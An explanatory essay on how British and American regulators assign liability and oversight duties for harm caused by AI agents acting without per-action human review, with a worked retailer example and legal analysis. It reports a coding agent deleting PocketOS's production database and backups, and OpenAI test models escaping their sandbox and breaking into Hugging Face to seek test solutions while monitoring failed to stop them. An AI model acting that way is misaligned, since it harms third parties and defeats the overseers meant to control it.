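# How regulators treat harm caused by AI agents that act without human review of each action

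## What autonomous agents do and the legal terms for their harms

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a code terminal. Most agents are built around a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. A chatbot's answer goes to a person, who can act on it or ignore it, whereas an agent's model produces commands that the surrounding software runs. The software feeds each result back to the model, which produces another command, until the task ends or something interrupts it. Businesses now use agents to answer customers, change records, and write and run code, and some shoppers let agents buy things for them.

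Often no person reviews an AI agent's action before it takes effect. If the action causes harm, someone must bear the loss, and someone may have failed to supervise the agent enough. Regulators have approached this problem differently. British and American authorities mostly apply existing law to the business that uses the agent. The European Union and South Korea have passed laws requiring human oversight of certain systems. Singapore and several security agencies put more emphasis on limits set before the agent starts. Another approach would make the companies that build the AI liable.

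The word "agent" can mislead because lawyers use it for a person with authority to act for somebody else. An AI agent is not a legal person in any of these jurisdictions. It owns nothing and cannot be sued, so every rule has to apply to a person or company behind it. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent (the "provider" in EU law). The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it permissions, such as a bank or a shop. There may also be a user, the person for whom the agent acts, such as a shopper with a personal agent. One company can fill two of these roles. Companies can also share a role, as when one trains a model and another builds an agent around it.

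### Actions and supervision

An action is a single step by an agent that changes something outside it, such as making a payment, sending a message or deleting a file. Cancelling an order is an action, unlike looking it up. The distinction is less clear for private data, because an agent that copies a confidential file harms the file's owner without changing the original. The simplest approach is to treat the copying as an action too.

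Regulators distinguish three ways of supervising an agent's actions. Under per-action review, a person approves each action before it takes effect; engineers call this a human in the loop. Under monitoring with power to stop, a person watches the agent and can halt it, but actions go ahead unless that person steps in. Under the third, nobody watches in real time, so the deployer depends on preset limits and an audit log it can read afterwards. Preset limits restrict what the agent may access, spend or change, how fast it may do so, and when it must ask a person. The audit log records the agent's instructions, permissions and actions.

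Real deployments mix per-action review with monitoring. A coding agent may run harmless commands unasked and pause for approval before riskier ones, and the person in charge can usually switch the pauses off. Per-action review can prevent the first harmful action, but monitoring can only stop the ones that follow. Monitoring is therefore less useful when harm builds up quickly, and in the first of two cases from 2026 the harm built up in seconds.

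### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small software firm, along with its backups. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's customers, mainly car-rental businesses, use its software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In an account given the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the firm's founder, Crane, said that some customers could not operate without the software.

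Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records significant data loss and trouble for the firm and its customers. According to Leib, PocketOS had its data back by 30 April, though in the meantime staff had been rebuilding what they could by hand.

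Nobody approved the deletion. Railway, which hosted the database, let a single command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on that same volume. The agent also had access to credentials that let it move from the test copy of the system, where it was supposed to be working, into the live one. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports these details and says that Crane blamed this set-up more than he blamed the model.

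He had a point, at least about prevention. A person watching the screen would have had nine seconds to understand what was happening before a single command had done all the damage. A confirmation step might have prevented it if the person answering had read it properly, and credentials that opened only the test copy would have prevented it even if nobody was paying attention. The case also fits the legal roles awkwardly. Anthropic and Cursor's maker were both developers, and PocketOS was the deployer and the first victim. Railway was neither developer nor deployer, but it was the company that could have added the confirmation step. The rental businesses had no part in these decisions but lost the use of their booking systems.

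### The Hugging Face intrusion

A much longer episode in July involved two AI companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people, to look for solutions to the exercises. OpenAI's main account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

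Hugging Face's records support reports that the attack involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The company's replay of the recovered log, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), contains 17,613 actions. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes the company's technical timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The attack averaged 163 actions an hour, through the nights and a weekend. Greenblatt (2026) counted about 700 participating agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

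The total of 17,600 steps covers only what Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. Many of these steps changed nothing. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed, and an engineer who worked on the reconstruction told her that the agent had made every destructive call to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The campaign lasted four and a half days, but agents were active in Hugging Face's own infrastructure for only two and a half of them, beginning on 11 July, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

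According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle uploaded datasets), took credentials for its cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. Other people were also affected. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had used four accounts on four other services.

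Much of this harm is hard to value in money. A company that knows a stranger has had its passwords must replace them all, and it pays for that work whether or not the stranger would have used them.

Eleven days passed between the agents' first recorded action and the discovery that they were OpenAI's. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, announced it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know which model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. Two days later an alert at OpenAI detected unusual activity in its research network. That activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nobody linked the two. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two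 of these credentials after the break-in, and that its investigation had found an OpenAI server address. OpenAI then knew that the agents were its own, and it told the public on 21 July.

So the identification came from a separate alarm and from two well-staffed companies comparing notes. A smaller victim might never have found out whom to hold responsible if the operator had no reason to look.

OpenAI supervised the tests through monitoring with power to stop. It had alerts and people able to halt the tests, but they did not begin to do so until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the company had not yet understood what this implied when the cybersecurity tests resumed in July. The power to stop the tests was of little use while the people who held it didn't know there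 was a problem. Hugging Face seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Dubach points out that the models were "autonomous" in the sense that they took many actions without anyone approving each step, but people had still chosen the goal, the tools and the permissions. A court or regulator will look at those choices to find a responsible party. In this case OpenAI both developed and deployed the models, so there was no second company to share the blame, whereas most businesses that use agents buy the model from someone else.

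### The cancelled orders

In an invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent built on another company's model. The agent can read orders, answer messages, give refunds and cancel orders. One night, when no staff are on duty, it wrongly cancels 4,000 accepted orders in an hour. The customers get their money back, but each loses £50 buying the same goods elsewhere. The legal terms separate the question of who owes the £200,000 from the question of what supervision was required.

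The retailer is the deployer and the model company is the developer. The customers are not users in the sense given above, because the agent was acting for the retailer. Their most direct claim is for breach of contract, because the retailer accepted their orders and did not deliver. A seller that fails to deliver generally has to compensate the buyer, however careful it was. But a retailer's terms may allow it to cancel, and few people go to court over £50. The wider debate is therefore mostly about other kinds of liability, and about what regulators can do when no customer sues.

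Fault liability is a duty to compensate for loss caused by a lack of reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the loss. Software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the question is whether the people who tested the agent, gave it the power to cancel orders and left it running unsupervised were careless.

How much care is reasonable? American lawyers often start from a 1947 judgment about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

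B < P × L

Suppose the retailer faces a one per cent chance each year of a night like this one. The expected loss is then 0.01 × £200,000, or £2,000 a year. A cap on hourly cancellations that costs £500 a year to maintain passes the test, so the retailer was careless not to have one. The retailer was entitled to do without a night supervisor, who would cost £40,000 a year, twenty times the expected loss. English courts weigh much the same factors without writing them as a formula. P, the yearly chance of harm, is hard to estimate because nobody has decades of records on how often service agents go wrong. If it were 25 per cent, the night supervisor would pass the test as well.

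Strict liability is a duty to compensate for harm even without carelessness. Under a strict rule for deployers, the retailer would owe the £200,000 even if it had set the cap, tested it and paid for the night shift. Supporters favour such rules because the victim does not have to argue about precautions. Critics object that a careful business pays as much for the same accident as a careless one, although the careful business should have fewer accidents.

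Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defective product, so here it would apply to the developer rather than the retailer. Claimants usually do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show a defect. That may be difficult with a general-purpose model, because the same model may have handled millions of orders correctly for other shops. Product liability law also mostly covers injury and property damage, so it will usually not cover a customer who has only paid £50 more for a kettle.

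Vicarious liability is one party's liability for another's wrong. If a night clerk had carelessly cancelled the orders, any liability of the clerk's would pass to the retailer as employer, however carefully it had hired and trained that clerk. As the law stands, this rule does not quite fit an AI agent, because it requires a wrong by somebody capable of committing one. A legislature or a court could extend the rule to software by analogy, which would leave the retailer with something close to strict liability.

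All these kinds of liability begin with a loss, but a business can breach an oversight duty, which is a legal duty to supervise a system, before any harm occurs. If the law required the retailer to have someone able to stop its agent at any hour, the retailer was in breach on the first night it left the agent alone, even though every order went through correctly. A regulator could have fined the retailer or ordered it to change the arrangement, although customers had nothing to claim. A retailer with an alert supervisor may also meet its oversight duty in full and still owe compensation, under its contracts or a strict liability rule, for orders that went wrong before the supervisor stopped the agent. In court, a breach of an oversight duty can help a claimant prove lack of care.

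The size of the loss depends on the kind of supervision. The agent was cancelling about 67 orders a minute. A supervisor who noticed and stopped it after ten minutes would have limited the damage to about 670 orders, or about £33,000. A preset limit of 100 cancellations an hour would have limited it to £5,000 without anyone watching. Reviewing each cancellation could in principle have prevented the loss entirely, but only if the retailer had enough staff working that night to review more than one a second, and if they had judged them correctly.

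## The case for relying on existing law: Britain

British regulators would treat the cancelled orders much as if an employee had cancelled them. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". The other British regulators take a similar view. On this view, no new liability rule is necessary, because contract, consumer, data protection and financial law already put duties on the business, and it keeps those duties when it hands the work to software.

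The argument starts from the fact that a company has always had to act through something else, such as staff, contractors, letters, tills or websites. A customer whose order never arrives does not have to show which of them failed. The retailer in the example chose to use an agent, decided what the agent could do and keeps whatever it saves on wages. It is also the only party its customers have dealt with, and they may never learn which company trained the model.

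Holding businesses to the same standard for agents and clerks also gives the retailer sensible incentives. If Parliament set a more lenient standard for agents, the retailer could reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with agents. If the standard for agents were stricter, the retailer would pay more for an agent's mistake than for the same mistake by a clerk, and might keep its clerks even if they made more mistakes. Under a single standard, the retailer does best to choose whichever causes less loss for the money it spends.

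A special law would also need a definition of an AI agent, which is hard to write. The CMA works with the regulators of finance, data protection and communications in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's 2026 paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, calls agentic AI "an evolving concept", and its working definition includes recommender systems as well as agents built on language models. A statute with such a wide definition would cover a lot of ordinary software, while a narrower one might miss new designs. A duty not to mislead customers already applies, and it doesn't require a definition of the tool that misled them.

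Businesses mostly like this approach. According to the IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI*, organisations told the regulators that they wanted no primary legislation specific to agents, but wanted more clarity about how current rules apply. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, asked regulators not to introduce new rules "prematurely" and to concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty". These organisations would bear the cost of new rules, so their preference is unsurprising. The British regulators have found the request for clarity harder to meet.

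Some evidence suggests that the approach encourages experiments, though more experiments do not show that customers are well protected. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that British banks led their European rivals in trying out agents with customers. It partly credited the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which lets firms test AI products under its supervision before a full release.

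### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known case on the point is Canadian. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

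Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He held that it was part of the airline's website. In a message to a lawyers' mailing list, the law professor Kelvin Low picked out this passage as one of the two that mattered most to him (Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

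If the airline had won on this point, Moffatt's only claim would have been against a program, which has no money to pay damages. Any business could then have avoided liability by letting software talk to its customers. The British approach depends on courts rejecting this argument, and it is hard to imagine a British court accepting it.

The decision gives less support to the comparison with an employee. The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, it found a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance by Moffatt, and a resulting loss. Air Canada was therefore liable for its own fault, rather than vicariously liable as an employer would be for an employee's. A company that had tested its chatbot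 thoroughly could try to distinguish its case from Moffatt's.

The chatbot only gave Moffatt bad advice. He read it and spent the money himself, so the tribunal had to decide whether he had relied on it. When an agent cancels an order, the customer has not relied on any statement.

The case also has little authority. It does not bind any British court, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), sent to the same mailing list, described it as "a low-level decision" with only a superficial analysis of the problem. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024) was more positive, and described the case as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If Sookman is right, the case supports the British position as an example, since a tribunal needed no new statute to deal with a new kind of software. But it was an easy case, with one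 customer, one company and a written record of what the chatbot had told him.

### What the British regulators expect

The CMA's guidance came first, on 9 March 2026. It is for businesses that use agents with their customers, including businesses that buy the agent from another company. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm RPC points out in its briefing *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is. The CMA can enforce that law without going to court first. It can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and may also be able to make the business compensate customers.

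The CMA expects a business to test an agent before using it, check its work regularly and correct it quickly when it goes wrong. Speed is especially important when the agent deals with large numbers of people. A business should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions.

The guidance is less clear on supervision. The CMA asks for "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent decides correctly, which engineers would take to mean reviewing each action. But in its worked examples, which include refunds and customer queries, the CMA only asks that someone with suitable experience review the agent's exchanges "regularly". A shop could do that by reading a sample every week. The CMA more likely intends this kind of regular review, since a business that had to approve every refund would gain little from an agent. But weekly sampling finds a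 wrong refund only after it has harmed the customer, so businesses have good reason to want clearer guidance.

The DRCF's foresight paper followed on 31 March. The four regulators wrote it to encourage discussion and warned readers not to take it as current or future policy. They sort AI services into five levels of autonomy. The right-hand column shows what each level would mean for the retailer's order desk.

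| Level | What the system does | At the order desk |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to one request at a time and takes no outside action | Summarises a complaint |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes the next, leaving a person to carry it out | Finds an order and suggests cancelling it |
| Operator | Completes a bounded task once a person has authorised it, then reports back | Cancels orders and sends refunds |
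| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work itself, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Notices a shortage, rearranges deliveries and asks before cancelling in bulk |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Runs the whole desk within a budget and an off switch |

The retailer's agent is at the operator level. In March the regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant or operator level and considered the top two levels largely theoretical. By July that judgement was out of date. OpenAI's test agents carried on the Hugging Face intrusion for days with nobody directing the individual steps, and they did not ask for approval of the high-impact ones.

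Legal duties are the same at every level of autonomy, though the difficulty of meeting them varies. The regulators say autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance", so the retailer owes its customers the same duty whether its software suggests a cancellation or carries it out. They recommend clear thresholds at which an agent must ask a person before continuing, which combines a preset limit with human review of each of the more serious actions. They also acknowledge a "many hands problem", in which the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it and the business that deploys it may each control part of what went wrong. Responsibility is even harder to establish when several agents pass errors to one another.

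In finance, the Mills Review, a long study of AI for the FCA, reached a similar conclusion by July. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes its finding that the regulatory framework "remains sound", with no separate AI rulebook to come. But according to Freshfields (2026), another law firm, the review also predicts growing pressure on several existing regimes as AI moves from helping people to acting for them, and recommends adapting those regimes step by step.

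In October the Information Commission, the data protection regulator still known as the ICO, made enquiries and issued a call for evidence, which creates no duties for businesses that use agents. Their duties come from data protection law, which binds any organisation that handles personal data and has rules on automated decisions. In the March paper, the ICO's requirements included traceable logs and "meaningful human involvement". Such involvement requires more than an occasional check of results, at least where an agent makes significant decisions about people. The ICO has applied this law to AI before. According to IAPP, the ICO took enforcement action over a chatbot run by the social media company Snap and later based guidance on the case.

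By the autumn the regulators had turned to personal agents, which act for a consumer rather than a shop. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), their joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about their work and what they expected of firms launching such products (DRCF, 2026). Neither document can impose a duty on a firm. According to *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), the regulators complained in the letter that firms' engagement had "not been consistently early or open", and their main request was for firms to talk to them before a launch. That request concerns regulators' supervision of firms more than supervision of an agent at work.

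Loosemore, who writes about digital government, approved of the letter but was irritated with the ministers who received it. To his knowledge, nobody senior in government had published a position on agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. A mistaken benefit claim may be much harder to put right than a bad purchase, which a shopper can return. The regulators have written about markets, leaving the question of public services to the government. So far the government has addressed agents only narrowly, though the cyber security bill has a clause about them.

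The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, issued on 24 November 2026, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The approach relies on two sets of rules that already bind financial firms, as Jessica Rusu of the FCA had indicated a year earlier. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. The senior managers regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business, so a bank cannot treat harm caused by an agent as nobody's responsibility. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) presented this as the main message for its readers, who run financial advice firms.

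Supervision is tighter in financial services than under the CMA's guidance. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm has to show it understands how much autonomy its systems have and what controls it needs "in real time and in stress situations", whether it built the systems or bought them. A monthly sample of transcripts would not meet that expectation, but a spending cap or a person with the power to stop the agent would each go some way towards it. On 30 November the FCA added examples of good and poor practice and told firms that agents need clear limits, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

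For technology companies, the more urgent question is whether they need the FCA's permission. An agent that starts out explaining mortgages may begin arranging them after an update. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company may have to reassess whether it needs permission each time it adds such a function. Albu reports the FCA's warning that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it, and that the FCA will use its powers against unauthorised services if it has to. Existing law therefore applies directly to some AI developers before any harm occurs, without a new liability rule.

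### Muse and the trouble with personal agents

Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in Britain on 24 November 2026. It had told the CMA of its plans several weeks before. On the day of the launch, the CMA (2026) said that Meta had since changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not describe the changes. It promised to watch how Muse worked in practice and to act if it had concerns.

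The CMA got changes quickly, before the first British customer signed up. It had leverage because an unfair term does not bind the consumer under British consumer law. It was also dealing with a well-known company that had given it notice. The regulators' complaint to ministers suggests that other firms have been less forthcoming, and a small foreign supplier might launch without giving notice.

The comparison with an employee also fits personal agents poorly. The retailer's agent works for the retailer, which is responsible for it, but Muse works for the shopper. The shopper would then be the employer and have to pay for the agent's mistakes, despite having no part in training or testing it. The CMA avoids this result by focusing on the supplier. It reasons that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works and where it fails, and it holds them responsible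 for acting on the risks. Suppliers must describe the agent accurately, make its access and autonomy easy for the user to control, and write terms without "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies".

A contract term can be fair and unsurprising and still leave the user with part of the loss. Much of the supervision also falls to the user. The CMA and the ICO advise people to check which actions need their approval and to consider starting in the most limited mode. Business Quarter reports that the FCA's consumer guidance describes several ways customers can choose to authorise an agent, such as approving individual transactions or letting it act within preset limits. A shopper who switches off approvals to save time breaks no rule, but may weaken a later complaint about what the agent bought.

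### The banks that blocked agents

The main objection to the British approach is that five large banks moved to block AI agents because it was unclear who would pay for a mistake. They would have had less reason to do so if existing law made that clear.

An invented case shows the difficulty. A shopper tells a personal agent to book a hotel for the first weekend in May, and the agent pays £400 for a non-refundable room on the second weekend. British shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days, but that right does not cover hotel bookings for particular dates, so someone has to bear the £400 loss. The shopper never agreed to that weekend. The hotel received a valid booking, and the agent's supplier has terms that told the shopper to check important purchases. The bank received an instruction from software that the shopper had given access. Under payment law, much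 depends on whether the shopper authorised the payment, and here the shopper authorised a booking but not this one.

A court could settle this, but hardly anyone will go to court over £400. Until a court rules, a bank may face the same dispute thousands of times. Blocking the agents costs the bank much less than handling those disputes, at least until customers start leaving for a bank that accepts agents.

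Albu reports that the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, or from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they might take on by doing so. The FCA has not told banks which way to decide, so refusing is an acceptable response to its questions. It does expect firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and how to help if something goes wrong. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers, where they could look for a common answer.

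The blocking does not prove that existing law has a gap, because the banks had other worries. In September a group of global banks warned that shopping agents were outpacing consumer protections and could expose card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*). A bank may also dislike having another company's software between itself and its customers. Defenders of the British approach can fairly reply that uncertainty is normal with a new technology and that the first few rulings usually reduce it.

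Britain's recent experience with payment fraud makes that reply less convincing. When fraudsters tricked people into sending them money, the victims had technically authorised the payments and often had no right to a refund. A voluntary code among banks produced uneven results, so Parliament acted. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. When an agent makes a mistaken payment, it can be similarly unclear what the customer agreed to, and UK Finance's phrase "specific points of genuine uncertainty" describes this problem rather well. A similar reimbursement scheme for agents would fit easily into British financial regulation, but it would still be a new liability rule, though a narrow one.

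### The cancelled orders under British law

The retailer's case is simpler than the hotel booking case, because only one business dealt with the customers and the agent was working for it. Buying the model from another company is no defence. The retailer owes the £200,000 for breach of contract, unless its terms allowed the cancellations and those terms were fair.

The retailer may also have broken consumer protection law, depending on what else happened. A single night of errors may not be enough. But if the agent told customers their goods were out of stock when the warehouse was full of them, the business made a false statement to its customers, and it would struggle to defend itself by arguing that no employee wrote the statement. Ignoring the complaints for a week would make things worse, because the CMA puts so much weight on quick correction when an agent deals with many people.

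With a worldwide turnover of £20 million, the retailer could be fined up to £2 million, ten times what its customers lost. If its turnover were only £2 million, the limit would be £300,000, because 10 per cent of turnover would be less than that. An order to compensate customers may matter more to them, because a single order could repay all 4,000.

Someone has to bring the case first, and a loss of £200,000 is small for a national regulator. According to the DRCF's March paper, the CMA uses its own agents to detect drip pricing, the practice of adding unavoidable charges late in a purchase. An automated search of shop websites can find hidden fees, but it would be less likely to detect orders that disappeared one night from a retailer's internal records.

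The retailer could have followed the CMA's guidance on supervision quite closely and still lost the money. It could have tested the agent, had an experienced manager read its exchanges every week and corrected the fault the next morning. Prompt correction would have helped the customers who had not yet bought their goods elsewhere. But the agent cancelled all 4,000 orders within an hour, and the guidance does not specifically call for a night supervisor or an hourly cap. A bank in the same position would find its supervision harder to defend, because the FCA expects controls that work in real time.

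The retailer might then try to recover its money from the model company. None of the British texts gives it a special right to do this, and the outcome would depend largely on their contract. RPC advises businesses to review these contracts now. A retailer that accepted the model company's standard terms may have agreed to bear this kind of loss, even if the fault was in the model.

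## The case for relying on existing law: the United States

American officials also hold businesses responsible for what their AI agents do, but they compare the agent to a tool, whereas British regulators compare it to an employee. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also objected to describing agents as if they were human, which he sees as a way for companies to escape liability. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, calls this the administration's clearest message so far about who is liable for agents.

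The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that software cannot commit a wrong unless it has a legal duty that it can breach. This is the main difficulty with vicarious liability, and treating the agent as a tool avoids it. A court can assess the conduct of the person using the agent without deciding whether the agent itself was negligent, as it would if the tool were a power drill.

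The comparison works less well when an agent does something nobody told it to do. For example, a retailer might ask its agent to deal with late orders, and the agent might cancel 4,000 good ones. Most disputes are likely to involve agents that didn't follow their instructions, a situation Ferguson's example doesn't cover.

Ferguson thinks product liability and consumer protection law should come before new legislation. If those prove insufficient, he thinks Congress might consider new powers, but it should not listen only to the established AI companies about how they would like to be regulated. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", meaning that records can show who gave the order. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this creates a federal standard in practice, under which a business needs a log of who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied. Ferguson's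 remark is weak support for such a standard, because he made it at a conference and it binds nobody. But a company that cannot show investigators who gave an order will find it hard to blame anyone else.

### From Rytr to the AI labs

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended the injury, so the law is well suited to an agent's mistakes.

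Ferguson used to be wary of applying Section 5 to AI companies. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the agency was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people might misuse a tool with many uses. By the end of 2025 he was chairman and the FTC had set aside the Rytr order. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency found that its own complaint had not alleged that Rytr created deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that customers would use the tool to break the law.

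In April 2026, FTC chair Ferguson was still telling lawmakers that the agency should not become a general regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). After the Hugging Face intrusion and similar disclosures by other companies, a senior FTC official said on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs. The agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, including those at METR, a research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to investigate their incidents independently. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes the investigation as the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The week before, Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents follow their instructions in cybersecurity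 tests that end in hacks.

Ferguson's two positions are more consistent than they look. Rytr supplied a tool to other people, and the FTC had not shown that it did any harm. OpenAI ran its own agents, which broke into another company. In both cases he would hold the user of the tool responsible. That approach doesn't address a common situation, in which a developer sells an agent to a retailer, the retailer uses it honestly, and the agent harms the retailer's customers. The reasoning in Rytr would protect the developer unless it knew or had reason to know of the danger, and more developers have reason to know after the incidents of 2026.

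The investigation may still not lead to a case. The FTC has often acted against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data, but those companies usually held the data themselves. Here, customers had given their files to Hugging Face, and the agents opened only five of their datasets. The FTC would need to show substantial injury to consumers, and most of the known cost fell on the company that had to clean up.

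A case based on deception might be easier. At the White House on 29 September, the heads of several AI companies signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce these promises. A company may have deceived the public if it says it will audit its systems and then doesn't, so a voluntary commitment can have some legal force without a new statute.

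The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, whereas its British counterpart, the CMA, can fine a business for a first breach of consumer law. The FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to change its conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to get refunds for consumers. The victims of an agent's mistake may therefore have to rely on state authorities or bring their own claims.

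### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada made a similar argument when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in a single small claim, whereas AB 316 rules it out in every Californian case the statute covers.

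The words "developed, modified, or used" in AB 316 cover many possible defendants. In the example of the cancelled orders, they cover the company that trained the model, any firm that adapted it, and the retailer. They also seem to cover a shopper whose personal agent harms somebody else, since the shopper "used" the AI. AB 316 does not rank these defendants or divide the loss among them.

It also leaves defendants' other defences intact. They can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. They might show that something else caused the loss, that no reasonable person would have expected it, or that someone else was wholly or partly to blame.

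Suppose instead that the retailer is in California and its customers have lost $200,000. AB 316 makes little difference to a claim for breach of contract, because such a claim generally does not depend on why the retailer failed to deliver.

AB 316 could matter in a negligence claim, although American courts are reluctant to allow such claims for purely financial losses. If a court did allow one, AB 316 would only prevent the retailer from arguing in its defense that the agent acted on its own. The customers would still have to prove every element of negligence. On the earlier figures, they could show carelessness because the retailer set no cap on hourly cancellations, even though a cap would have cost a quarter of the expected loss.

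Suppose instead that the retailer had tested the agent properly and capped it at 100 cancellations an hour. The agent makes the same error and wrongly cancels 100 orders before the cap stops it, and the customers lose $5,000 in total. AB 316 still prevents the retailer from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but the customers must also prove negligence. Their claim fails because the retailer took reasonable care.

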